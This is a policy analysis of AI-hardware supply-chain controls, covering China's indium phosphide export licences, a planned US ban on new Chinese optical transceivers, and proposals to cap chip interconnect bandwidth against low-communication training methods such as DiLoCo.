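The Netherlands and Japan belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so they have agreed to its common entries on lasers, modulators and optical switching. Washington's recent efforts to coordinate with them have focused on chip-making tools. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes a bill, introduced on 2 April 2026, that would tighten controls on high-end tools and align them with Dutch and Japanese rules. Photonic chips do not depend on those tools. If the United States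 alone controlled photonic know-how or parts, Chinese companies could look for them in any allied country with its own photonics industry.

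## China's export licences for indium phosphide

China has required a licence to export indium phosphide since February 2025. Manufacturers build the lasers for most fast optical transceivers on this crystal. The American proposal on silicon photonics, by contrast, has not become a rule.

### Why the lasers need indium phosphide

Indium phosphide is a compound of phosphorus and indium, a metal that zinc refineries produce as a by-product. Unlike silicon, it is good at turning electric current into light. When an electron drops to a lower energy level in indium phosphide or a related alloy, much of the energy it loses becomes light, whereas in silicon nearly all of it becomes heat. A silicon photonics module therefore needs a laser made of another material.

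The laser also has to produce the right wavelength. To get infrared light at 1,310 nanometres, laser makers grow thin layers of an alloy on a polished slice of crystal, called a substrate. The atoms in the layers have to line up with those in the substrate, because mismatches cause defects that ruin the laser. Indium phosphide has the right atomic spacing for alloys that emit at 1,310 nanometres and at the longer wavelengths that telephone networks use. Gallium arsenide, the main alternative, suits shorter wavelengths, which in practice work only for links of up to about a hundred metres. Manufacturers use indium phosphide as the substrate for more than half of the optical chips in fast transceivers and co-packaged optics, according to *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026).

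### The announcement of February 2025

On 4 February 2025, China's commerce ministry and customs administration added indium phosphide, trimethylindium and triethylindium to the country's list of dual-use goods, with immediate effect (Ministry of Commerce, *公布对钨、碲、铋、钼、铟相关物项实施出口管制的决定*, 2025). The latter two chemicals supply the indium when a laser maker grows layers on a substrate. The control also covers the know-how for producing all three compounds, including process settings.

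The entry sets no threshold for size, purity or performance and names no country, so exporting any indium phosphide to any country requires a licence. The announcement does not list finished lasers or transceivers. Chinese factories can therefore buy indium phosphide at home, build it into transceivers and export those without this licence.

Indium metal is not in the announcement either, although Aaj TV's *White House gets small rare earth win* (2026), a Reuters story, describes indium itself as controlled. The same story reports that Chinese indium exports fell by about two thirds in the 14 months after February 2025, but that figure is poor evidence of the licences' effect on indium phosphide. Another Reuters story, AsiaOne's *China tightens indium export checks as AI demand increases* (2026), reports that two buyers of the metal had noticed closer customs checks, but Reuters found no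 blocked shipments.

Exporters must apply to the commerce ministry and, according to NTD's *China Issues New Mineral Export Controls After US Imposes Tariffs*, provide detailed information about the overseas buyer. Individual licences last up to one year and general licences up to three, according to Yicai Global's *Yunnan Germanium Soars by Limit After Securing Large Indium Phosphide Order* (2026).

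The ministry says the licences are meant to protect national security and interests and to meet international obligations such as non-proliferation. Indium phosphide has military uses, since manufacturers also make radio-frequency and infrared chips on it. But the announcement came just after new American tariffs on Chinese goods, which suggests security was not the only motive.

### What the truces left in place

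After a summit in Busan in October 2025, the White House said that China had committed to "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. China did not do so for indium phosphide. That November, it suspended part of a 2024 notice that had generally prohibited exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened reviews of graphite. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China has extended this suspension to 27 January 2027, and does not list indium among the materials covered. China also extended a pause on some rare-earth restrictions by two months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*), but indium is not a rare earth.

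The licence requirement was therefore still in force in November 2026, and only the pace of approvals had changed. After a summit in Beijing in mid-May 2026, the White House said China would address American concerns about shortages of several minerals, including indium. Han's *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (2026) reports that China began approving a new batch of indium phosphide exports later that month, but that industry sources considered the relief limited. AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) reports that American officials were still pressing China on 6 November to deliver the minerals it had promised.

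### Delays, prices and shortages

The control's effects are easiest to see in the accounts of AXT, an American company that makes most of its substrates in China through its subsidiary Tongmei. AXT and Sumitomo Electric of Japan together produce almost 80 per cent of the world's indium phosphide substrates, and JX Advanced Metals, also of Japan, produces about 10 per cent (Chen and Mo, 2026, *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*).

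AXT received its first export permits in late June 2025, almost five months after the control began. The revenue figures below come from two Semiconductor Today articles, *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* and *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*.

| Quarter | AXT's indium phosphide revenue | Share of AXT's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $3.6 million | 20% |
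| July to September 2025 | $13.1 million | 47% |
| January to March 2026 | $13.6 million | 51% |
| April to June 2026 | $30.7 million | 64% |
| July to September 2026 | $54.3 million | 74% |

In May 2026, AXT still called export permits "the most significant challenge we currently face". Coherent, an American maker of lasers and transceivers that buys from AXT, warned investors of an indium phosphide shortage that month. About a week later, its chief executive flew to Beijing with President Trump, partly to raise the licence delays. An analyst at SemiAnalysis said that Lumentum, another American laser maker, had sold all its output through 2028. The same analyst told Chen and Mo that AXT's permit delays had disrupted two Taiwanese companies, VPEC and LandMark. The head of the Welsh company IQE called access to substrates a growing risk for the whole chip industry, according to *China has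 70% of a material AI needs, IQE’s CEO warns* (2026). The 70 per cent in that headline is China's share of indium metal, not of indium phosphide.

The average price of a six-inch substrate rose by 250 per cent after the control began, from about $1,400 to $5,000. Even the higher price adds little to the cost of a transceiver. If each laser took up half a square millimetre (a round figure for illustration), a six-inch wafer would hold about 35,000 lasers, and the substrate for each would cost about 14 cents. Even if nine out of ten failed, the substrate would cost only about $1.40 per working laser. The control therefore hurts laser makers mainly when they can't get wafers at all.

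### Licensing or demand

AI data centres were buying far more optical equipment during the same period, so licensing explains only part of the shortage.

China's export licensing explains most of AXT's weak second quarter in 2025. The company's indium phosphide revenue was 3.6 times as high in the third quarter, once it had permits, and demand is unlikely to have grown that fast in three months. Some of the jump presumably came from delayed orders. If demand was the same in both quarters and AXT filled every delayed order in the third, its indium phosphide revenue without the control would have been about $8.4 million in each. Even on that assumption, licensing cut its second-quarter indium phosphide sales by more than half.

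The growth in 2026 has more to do with demand. AXT's indium phosphide revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, and the export approvals in late May probably came too late to explain much of that. Sales to Chinese laser makers need no export licence, and they more than doubled for the second quarter in a row. China accounted for over half of AXT's total revenue. The number of wafers sold grew less than revenue, because prices rose and customers moved to larger wafers.

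By the third quarter of 2026, AXT was rationing its Chinese customers as well as its foreign ones. Semiconductor Today's *Nanjing-based Casela to buy $25.4m of InP wafers from AXT’s Tongmei* reports that Nanjing Casela Technologies agreed to pay for its entire 2027 supply, worth $25.4 million, before the end of 2026. Chinese buyers need no export licence, so their shortage must come mainly from a lack of production capacity. If the ministry approved every licence application at once, foreign laser makers would get more of AXT's wafers, but Chinese laser makers would get fewer until AXT had expanded.

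Licensing caused much of the disruption in 2025, but by late 2026 it mostly affected who got the available wafers. That still matters to Coherent and Lumentum, because their Chinese competitors can buy from AXT without waiting for an export licence.

The control's effect on prices is harder to separate from the effect of rising demand. Prices began to rise when China introduced the control, but demand grew over the same months. Sumitomo told Reuters that the control had not affected its production, but it could not make up the shortfall because it reportedly uses much of its output itself.

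### Where the new capacity is

The control gives foreign buyers a reason to find other suppliers, and those suppliers have reason to expand because the substrate sells for three and a half times its old price. But a new plant usually takes two to three years to open, according to analysts cited by Chen and Mo. A company that started building when the control took effect would finish between early 2027 and early 2028, while one that waited until the shortage of May 2026 would finish between mid-2028 and mid-2029.

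Some companies outside China are expanding production. JX Advanced Metals announced in 2025 that it would make more substrates at its Isohara works in Japan, with the increase planned for around fiscal 2027. It makes about a tenth of the world's substrates, so doubling its output would add only about 10 per cent to world supply. American photonics companies are trying to make their own substrates. LandMark signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo in April 2026. Coherent said it would double the indium phosphide wafer capacity of its Texas plant in 2026 and more than double it again by the end of 2027. This may mean capacity to make lasers on wafers rather than the wafers themselves, in which case Coherent will need more substrates.

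Coherent agreed to pay AXT $22.3 million in advance to reserve six-inch capacity for three years, according to Wang (2026) in *InP supply crunch leaves South Korea exposed*. In November 2026, it signed a letter of intent to buy at least $601 million of substrates over three years from another Chinese supplier, Guangdong Xianrui. Yicai Global's *China’s Optics Technology Pens USD601 Million InP Substrates Supply Deal* (2026) reports that these are for Coherent's plants in Switzerland and Sweden. Lumentum has reserved capacity at AXT until the end of 2031, with two deposits of $43.5 million. Applied Optoelectronics, a Texas company, ordered 180,000 four-inch substrates a year from Yunnan Germanium, starting in 2027. The first year's supply costs $194 million, or about $1,080 per wafer.

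This money is helping to pay for more production in China:

- AXT doubled its capacity by August 2026 and plans to double it again in 2027. Investors have agreed to put at least $285 million into Tongmei, partly for that purpose, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT raises private equity financing of up to $545m in Tongmei*.
- Yunnan Germanium is tripling its capacity to the equivalent of 450,000 four-inch wafers a year. It announced the project in April 2026 and expects construction to take 18 months, so the new lines should be ready around October 2027. Its present capacity of 150,000 is less than Applied Optoelectronics alone has ordered for 2027.
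- Guangdong Xianrui plans to produce 40 tonnes of indium phosphide crystal a year.

China's licence requirement has done little so far to reduce foreign dependence on its indium phosphide, and may have increased it. Demand is so high that buyers want every wafer they can get, including Chinese ones that might arrive late. The incentive to build plants outside China could have more effect after 2028, when those begun during the shortage start to open.

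### Licences compared with a ban

A complete ban would be simpler to enforce than licensing, but it would cost China more. Tongmei and its Chinese competitors would lose their foreign sales, and foreign laser makers would have no reason to delay paying for plants elsewhere. China came close to a ban with its 2024 notice on gallium and germanium exports to the United States, but suspended the notice in November 2025.

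Licensing lets the ministry decide which buyers get supplies and when, and change its mind without publishing a new rule. The Biden and Trump administrations could similarly approve or refuse individual sales of AI chips. The 2024 notice still bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users, and that ban should now cover indium phosphide because it is on the dual-use list. China can therefore cut off military buyers completely while supplying commercial ones.

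Paul Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on China, told Chen and Mo that Beijing was developing "a more granular 'materials chokepoint' toolkit". The approvals that followed the Beijing summit fit that description, but the timing alone does not prove that officials had been withholding licences as leverage. There is also little sign that they favour Chinese-owned exporters, and a source at a major Chinese producer said there was no evidence that the government would prefer domestic companies to AXT.

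The licences make it riskier for the United States to impose new controls on optical equipment, because China could respond by slowing approvals for American laser makers without announcing it.

Licensing makes it harder for buyers to plan than a ban would. Applied Optoelectronics' contract runs for five years, so its supplier would need at least five individual licences or two general ones, and the volumes after the first year depend on getting them. This uncertainty encourages buyers to look for other suppliers, but it also makes investors cautious about new plants. A company could spend three years building a plant in Japan or Texas and open it just as China approves every application and prices fall. Investors would face less of that risk under a ban, so intermittent supply may protect China's position for longer.

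## The US plan to bar new Chinese optical transceivers

American data centres buy large numbers of optical transceivers from Chinese companies. In August 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration wanted to restrict those purchases and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese models. According to the Reuters story in Gulf Times, *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026), officials hoped to publish the measure before the end of the year but might still change or shelve it. By early December the FCC had apparently not published it.

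The ban would restrict American imports, so it would not limit what Chinese data centres can buy. Its stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service in American data centres. Officials also want to avoid depending on parts that would be hard to remove later. *美国被曝拟禁止进口中国新型号光模块* (2026), a hostile account of the plan on the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that officials had Huawei in mind. American telephone companies installed Huawei's equipment years ago, and removing it has been slow, expensive and incomplete.

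### How the FCC can block an import

Most electronic devices need an FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC cannot authorise anything on its Covered List, which names communications equipment and services that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that a newly listed product can enter the country only if it already has an authorisation or its maker gets an exemption, called a conditional approval.

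Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2020, the FCC can list a product only after a determination from Congress, the Commerce Department or another body with national security expertise. A second Guancha article, *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), explains that the equipment must also have a risky capability, such as routing or viewing users' data. A transceiver does not route data, but the Act also covers equipment that poses any other unacceptable risk to national security, so this condition is unlikely to stop a listing.

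The process can be very quick. On 27 July 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House issued determinations on foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots, and the FCC listed both the next day, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). The FCC has also had to correct such listings, removing some drones within two weeks of adding them and narrowing the definition of inverters within a month. The first version of a transceiver ban might also be revised soon after it is issued.

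The planned import ban is separate from a rule that the FCC adopted on 22 July. Reuters' sources still described the ban as under consideration in November. The July rule, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), bars new devices that contain "logic-bearing" components from companies on the Covered List. BTW Media counts transceivers among those components, so a new switch with a Huawei transceiver inside could not get an authorisation. The rule does not affect modules from Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, the two largest Chinese transceiver makers, because neither company is on the list. Some September headlines referred to this rule when they reported that Chinese transceivers had escaped the FCC's restrictions, including *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026).

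### What counts as new

Models that the FCC has already authorised could stay on sale. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *光被禁，雷声大雨点小？* (2026), these include the 800 Gb/s modules now in use and authorised versions of the 1,600 Gb/s modules that are replacing them. But under the FCC's rules any new variant of an authorised device needs a new authorisation, so a manufacturer that redesigned an authorised 1,600 Gb/s module might be unable to sell the improved version.

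The ban might also be much narrower, covering only modules that carry 3,200 Gb/s. AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley told clients about this possibility in October, and that two of Reuters' sources confirmed officials were considering it. Morgan Stanley does not expect volume production of those modules until 2028, or widespread installation until 2029. With that threshold, a ban published at the end of 2026 would block almost no purchases for at least a year.

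The exemption for approved models may not be permanent. The FCC has banned imports of older, previously authorised equipment from companies it had listed by 2024, including Huawei and Hikvision (FDD, 2026). It has also proposed time limits on authorisations and a simpler procedure for revoking them. A data-centre operator that chooses an approved Chinese module in 2027 can't be certain of getting replacements in 2030.

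### What counts as Chinese

Huxiu says the FCC could define a Chinese transceiver by where it is assembled, where its main components come from, or the nationality of the company that makes it. The choice matters because the big Chinese makers no longer manufacture only in China. 半导体产业纵横's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, a Chinese trade article from September 2026, reports that Innolight and other leading suppliers have been expanding in Thailand and Malaysia since 2024. It claims that by 2025 their factories outside China could meet American demand on their own. If that is true, a ban based on final assembly in China would mostly change where these suppliers assemble transceivers for American customers.

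The FCC's other recent listings instead cover products made anywhere outside the United States, whatever the maker's nationality, and the government then exempts suppliers it trusts. To count as domestic, a product must come from an American factory, and American parts must normally make up more than 65 per cent of the cost of its components. According to Guancha's account of the Reuters story, the FCC planned something similar for transceivers, with exemptions for many non-Chinese suppliers. Innolight's Thai factories would not help it avoid such a rule without an exemption. American companies that make modules abroad would also need exemptions, though they would presumably get them.

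### The size of China's share

The most widely reported figure for China's share of the market is 56 per cent. It comes from an analysis by the research firm TrendForce, published on I-Connect007, and measures the share of the world's modules made in factories in China. A Tom's Hardware headline in Martindale (2026), *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, calls it China's "global market share", but the two differ because Chinese companies also produce abroad and foreign companies may produce in China. *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (권, 2026) gives higher figures for 2025 from Counterpoint, another research firm, which counts by company.

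| What the figure measures | Share of world total | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Modules made in China | 56% | Reported August 2026 |
| Units shipped by Chinese companies | About two thirds | 2025 |
| Chinese companies' revenue from data-communication modules | About 60% | 2025 |
| Chinese companies' share of 800 and 1,600 Gb/s modules | 65–70% | Reported August 2026 |
| Innolight's share of data-centre modules | 23–27% | Reported August 2026 |

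The last row comes from the Chinese magazine Caijing's *美国拟禁止进口中国新款光模块，影响几何？* (2026). It also cites LightCounting, a firm that tracks the optical industry, which put the 2025 market for Ethernet data-centre modules at about $23.8 billion. Innolight ranked first by revenue and Eoptolink second. Seven of the top ten were Chinese, counting Source Photonics, which is Chinese-owned but operates from the United States. The other three were the American companies Coherent (third), Lumentum (fifth) and Marvell (ninth).

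The two leading Chinese suppliers, Innolight and Eoptolink, depend mainly on foreign orders. Innolight earned 61.7 per cent of its revenue in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, and its customers include Nvidia, Google, Meta and Amazon. Eoptolink earned more than 94 per cent of its revenue outside China in the same quarter, nearly all of it from large North American cloud companies. In April 2026, according to 半导体产业纵横, Google ordered 12 million near-packaged optical units, a newer design, for its next AI clusters and split the whole order between the two companies.

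### What a compromised module could do

Sabotage would be the simplest attack. A modern transceiver contains a small controller that runs the manufacturer's software, and that software could switch the module off on a set date or when it receives a certain signal. It could also let more errors through, which would be harder to notice. A ring of chips can pass data around only as fast as its slowest link allows, so a few bad modules could slow a very large training run.

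Stealing data would be harder. An 800 Gb/s module passes 100 GB every second in each direction, more than an H100 can hold in its memory, so it could not store much of what it carries, though some secrets, such as passwords and encryption keys, are only a few bytes long. The module also has no network connection of its own, so it would have to hide the stolen data in the traffic passing through it and get that traffic out of the building. An industry source told Caijing that transceivers only convert signals, without collecting or storing data, and that the risk of a leak is close to zero. That is a fair description of normal modules, but the concern is about altered ones. Operators can protect data by encrypting it before it reaches the module, but encryption would not keep the module from failing.

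Malware is a third possibility. A switch reads identification and temperature data from each module through a separate control connection. A malicious module could use that connection to attack the switch, but only if the switch's software had a flaw to exploit.

The government has published less evidence for this plan than for some earlier bans. Its March 2026 determination on home routers cited attacks, including the Chinese hacking campaigns Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. The FCC had said nothing publicly about transceivers by mid-November, and the Reuters story that month cites no case of a compromised module. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington advisory firm, told Reuters in August that transceivers "definitely pose a risk" and argued for securing the supply chain from the start. Officials may have classified evidence. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Innolight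 to its list of companies that it says support the Chinese military. Innolight denies that it does. The listing, even if correct, is not evidence that anyone has tampered with the company's products.

The exemption for approved models also does not fit well with a fear of spying. If officials thought that Chinese modules already contained malware, they would be unlikely to let data centres keep millions of them and buy more of the same models. The plan makes more sense as a way to limit dependence on Chinese suppliers. Beijing could order Innolight and Eoptolink to stop shipping during a crisis, and a gradual ban would give American buyers time to find other suppliers first.

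### Objections from Microsoft and the industry

In November 2026 Reuters reported that Microsoft and several other companies and trade groups had pressed the administration to drop the plan. The companies argued that a ban would slow data centre construction and could do lasting damage to the American lead over China in AI. Microsoft and a few other companies had met White House advisers on science and national security a few weeks after the August story. Microsoft has 35 American data centres under construction and another 134 planned, according to the market intelligence company Cleanview.

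The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group, had already written to the FCC on 13 August. According to the Chinese investor site 金融界's *FCC扰动再迎积极信号！光模块“一刀切”纳入限制清单概率进一步降低* (2026), ITI wanted the Covered List to stay focused on companies and products with clear links to foreign adversaries, and particularly opposed listing all foreign-made transceivers. ITI's general counsel, John Miller, told Reuters that a ban might bring the data-centre build-out "to a halt", because cloud companies have already bought many of the AI chips and would have no way to connect them.

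In a network with three layers of switches, optical links throughout and full bandwidth at every layer, each AI chip needs about six transceivers: two for the link from its adapter to the first switch, and two for each of the two links between switch layers. A cluster of 300,000 chips would need about 1.8 million transceivers.

A shortage would do far more harm than a price rise. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs $40,000 and each of its six modules costs $1,000. If the price of the modules doubled, the chip and its optics would cost $52,000 instead of $46,000, or 13 per cent more. If the modules did not arrive, the $40,000 chip would sit idle. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Counterpoint analyst Neil Shah expects both effects to some degree, with higher costs for companies such as Amazon and Microsoft and lower use of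 their AI chips.

Miller's prediction fits a sudden ban on the modules that data centres are buying now, but the plan Reuters described would exempt approved models, so projects already under way could go ahead as designed. The greater risk is to later projects that need redesigned 1,600 Gb/s modules, though a threshold of 3,200 Gb/s would mostly remove that risk until 2028. How bad the delays would be after that depends on how fast other suppliers expand. TrendForce thinks American customers cannot do without modules made in China in the short term, but that this kind of pressure will lead them to use more manufacturers elsewhere.

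The industry has won a similar argument before. Huxiu reports that in 2025 heavy lobbying by cloud companies got transceivers exempted from new tariffs. This time, however, the House Select Committee on China wants the FCC to go ahead with the plan, and the bill lawmakers introduced in September would keep Chinese modules out of sensitive federal systems whatever the FCC does.

### Reactions in China and among American suppliers

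China's embassy in Washington promised in August to take all necessary measures against any action that seriously harmed Chinese interests. In November it accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies. Neither statement named a countermeasure, but investors seem to have expected one involving indium phosphide. Shares in Yunnan Germanium, which makes the material, rose by the daily limit on 5 August, the day after the first Reuters story. Innolight's shares fell by about 14 per cent that day before closing 7 per cent down.

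An industry source told Caijing that the plan might be meant to put pressure on Beijing before the AI talks due in September, and noted that earlier American threats against Chinese transceivers had not been carried out. The talks have since taken place and the plan has not been dropped, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely.

Among American companies, Coherent and Lumentum have the most to gain from a ban. In *US curbs on Chinese data-center optics open orders to non-China suppliers*, Liu (2026) expected a ban to send business to suppliers outside China. But a report by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, found that the two companies have competitive technology but lack the scale to replace Chinese vendors. Lumentum's output is reportedly sold out through 2028, so extra orders would only lengthen its backlog for some time. Both companies would benefit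 more from a later ban than an immediate one.

Other American suppliers would lose business. Marvell and Broadcom sell signal-processing chips to Chinese module makers. Marvell also sells its own modules, so it could lose chip orders but gain module orders. Broadcom and Nvidia belong to ITI, the group that has opposed the ban most openly.

### The foreign parts inside Chinese modules

An export control on finished transceivers would deny China very little. According to Caijing, the Chinese manufacturer Innolight earns about 90.6 per cent of its revenue abroad, which leaves about 9.4 per cent from China. It could double its domestic sales by redirecting about a tenth of its exports. An American import ban might help Chinese data centres slightly, because manufacturers would need other customers for the modules that Americans could no longer buy.

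The parts inside transceivers are a better target for export controls. The digital signal processor in a fast module cleans up the electrical signal as it enters and leaves, and Chinese manufacturers buy many of these processors from Marvell and Broadcom. 권 also reports that Chinese companies make few of the high-end optoelectronic parts they need and depend on foreign suppliers for some of the most important ones. American and Japanese companies are among the leading makers of the fastest lasers.

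Controlling signal processors would probably give more leverage over the most advanced modules than controlling lasers. Few companies design the processors, and the newest versions need advanced manufacturing processes, which existing controls on chip-making tools already make difficult for China. Lasers do not need such small features, and China has its own indium phosphide and its own laser makers. A control on lasers would also need Japan's help. However, every module needs a light source, while the linear modules in Huawei's CloudMatrix work without a signal processor, although they place stricter demands on the rest of the link. Chinese data centres could also connect their chips with a larger number of slower modules, which would cost more and use more power.

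If they had any warning, Chinese companies could also stockpile signal processors, which are small and easy to store, as they did with high-bandwidth memory.

Simply refusing to supply the Chinese manufacturers would hurt American buyers most. If Innolight could not get signal processors and had to stop making the modules that use them, about 62% of the lost sales would have been to American customers and about 9% to Chinese ones, assuming those modules sell in the same proportions as its products generally. For Eoptolink, the Chinese share would be less than 6%. The United States would cause the shortage that Microsoft and ITI fear, and the shortage would affect models that the FCC's plan would have left alone.

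BIS could write a narrower control that licenses signal processors and lasers on condition that the finished modules leave China, much as it does with some older high-bandwidth memory. Or it could allow deliveries only to factories in Thailand and Malaysia, for modules with a named foreign buyer. American data centres would then keep their supply, and Chinese ones would have to use modules with domestic parts. However, inspectors could easily overlook a few thousand missing signal processors in shipments of millions.

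Even a control that worked as intended would leave American buyers exposed to retaliation. China could slow its indium phosphide licences again, or tell Innolight and Eoptolink to serve Chinese customers first. Either step would hurt American data centres far more than the control itself. The United States therefore has a reason to reduce its dependence before it restricts the parts. The obvious place to start is with 3,200 Gb/s modules, since no data centre relies on them yet. BIS could restrict the signal processors for those modules before Chinese companies had stockpiled any, and Coherent, Lumentum and others would have until 2028 to build enough capacity to supply American buyers.

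## Proposals to limit how many chips can be networked

The controls and bans discussed so far restrict who may buy a product. Some researchers propose letting buyers have the chips but restricting how they network them, either through a limit built into each chip or through slow network equipment that inspectors check. A data centre could then run AI models for customers but not train a very large one. Whether this would work depends on how much data a training run has to move, and the best published methods now move thousands of times less than ordinary training does.

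### Fixed sets

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND introduced the "fixed set" in 2024. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes it as a small set of chips that have fast links to one another but that the owner cannot easily connect to other chips. BIS asked for comments on a similar design in 2023, giving the example of 256 chips with a 1 GB/s limit on outside traffic.

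To enforce this, each chip has to recognise the other members of its set. The maker could give every chip a secret cryptographic key that proves its identity, and load the list of members before shipping. The chip also needs a limiter on every route by which data can leave. Limiting only NVLink would repeat a mistake of the 2022 rule, because a network adapter reaches the chip's memory through a different connection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the RAND work found that the H100 already counts the traffic on both connections, and that designers could add logic to keep that traffic below a licensed maximum.

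The main difficulty is stopping the owner from removing the limit. Ansari considers the existing counters the cheapest starting point but the weakest, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and the chip's control software can access them. Alternatively, a second, secure processor could control which chips the AI chip may communicate with, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms inside the chip itself would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

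BIS's example limit of 1 gigabyte per second (8 Gb/s) also looks too high, because several teams have trained models of 10 billion parameters or more over slower links. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which occupies about 810 GB, would load onto the chips in under 14 minutes at 1 GB/s, but a much lower limit on incoming data would make loading hard. BIS's example restricted only one direction, so a stricter version could leave incoming data fast and slow outgoing data much further, since chips running a model for users send out very little data.

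### Small pods with slow links outside

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, wanted a limit that two rival governments could check without seeing each other's models, data or code. They propose dividing a data centre into pods of about 128 chips, with the normal fast links between chips in the same pod. Data entering or leaving a pod passes through equipment with a physical switch that allows either 400 Gb/s or only 1 Mb/s.

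Inspectors would visit at random, watch the switches through cameras and monitor the supply of cables, so that nobody could pass off a fast link as a slow one. They might also have to enclose each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for training. The operator would be allowed to use the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, because loading Llama 3.1 405B at 1 Mb/s would take 75 days.

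Combining the 140 GB gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 26 days at 1 Mb/s and 5.6 seconds at 400 Gb/s, according to the ring formula. Ordinary training repeats this step at every update, and a large run can have more than 100,000 updates.

Scher and Thiergart nevertheless aim to make large training runs only about 100 times slower, because they assume that a cheating government would use much more economical methods. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B on pods of 128 H100s:

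| Traffic for one pod | Speed in one direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 MB/s |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) |
| Reading users' text at full speed | 85 KB/s |

In ordinary training, each pod sends a gradient of about 810 GB every 6.2 seconds. Scher and Thiergart suppose that the cheater compresses the data 100-fold and exchanges it a hundredth as often. Even then, the limit is about a hundredth of the remaining traffic. Text still fits under the limit because an uncompressed token takes only 17 bits.

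Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on four A100 chips in two machines. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the machines, while a language model answering questions sent about 10 KB/s. Image generation peaked at around 700 KB/s, more than five times Scher and Thiergart's limit, so a data centre that serves images would need a higher limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set theirs at 1 MB/s, or 8 Mb/s. Their monitor was software on the operator's own machines, and they acknowledge that an operator could easily fake its readings, so the test supports their choice of threshold more than their method of enforcement.

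### Training with fewer exchanges

The main technical objection to both proposals is that chips can train a model together without exchanging data at every update. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for H steps, often between 30 and 500, on its own share of the text. The groups then work out how far their copies have moved on average:

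Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

M is the number of groups, θ is the set of parameters they all started from, and θ₁ to θ_M are the parameters each group has reached. The training program treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. It carries over some momentum from earlier updates, which gives a much better model than plain averaging. Every group then starts again from the new θ.

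DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H, but each exchange is still as large as before. A later version spreads the load by sending different parts of the model at different steps, while the chips keep calculating. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which a slow or broken group no longer delays the others.

On slow links, communication can take longer than training even when clusters exchange updates less often. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-billion-parameter model on three clusters with 1 Gb/s between them. By the ring formula, each cluster has to send 533 GB per exchange, which takes 1.18 hours, while the 500 one-second training steps between exchanges take about eight minutes. Qi and colleagues therefore also compress the updates and send them during the next round of training.

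### The largest published runs

Most of the *DiLoCoX* team works for China Mobile, and it used A800s, which Nvidia designed to pass the 2022 bandwidth test. Qi and colleagues report that their method trained a 107-billion-parameter model 357 times as fast as training with ordinary exchanges over the same 1 Gb/s network.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over the public internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 groups contributed at a time, each with at least eight Blackwell chips. After every 30 steps, each group sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in its update, at two bits each, and kept the rest to add to later updates. This made the update 146 times smaller, counting the bits that record each value's position. Each round took 20 minutes of calculation and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were calculating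 about 94.5 per cent of the time.

Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of at most 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. These speeds are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds, because downloading 19 compressed updates of about 2 GB each at 500 Mb/s would take ten minutes. The figures roughly fit if the limits applied to each chip, since a group of eight could then download at about 4 Gb/s.

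| Run | Parameters | Links between groups | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCoX, 2025 | 107 billion | 1 Gb/s | "Negligible" loss compared with ordinary training |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | Internet, speed not given | Below a centrally trained model with 7 billion parameters |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up | Close to older, centrally trained models of similar size |
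| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | 2–5 Gb/s | Equal to training in one data centre |

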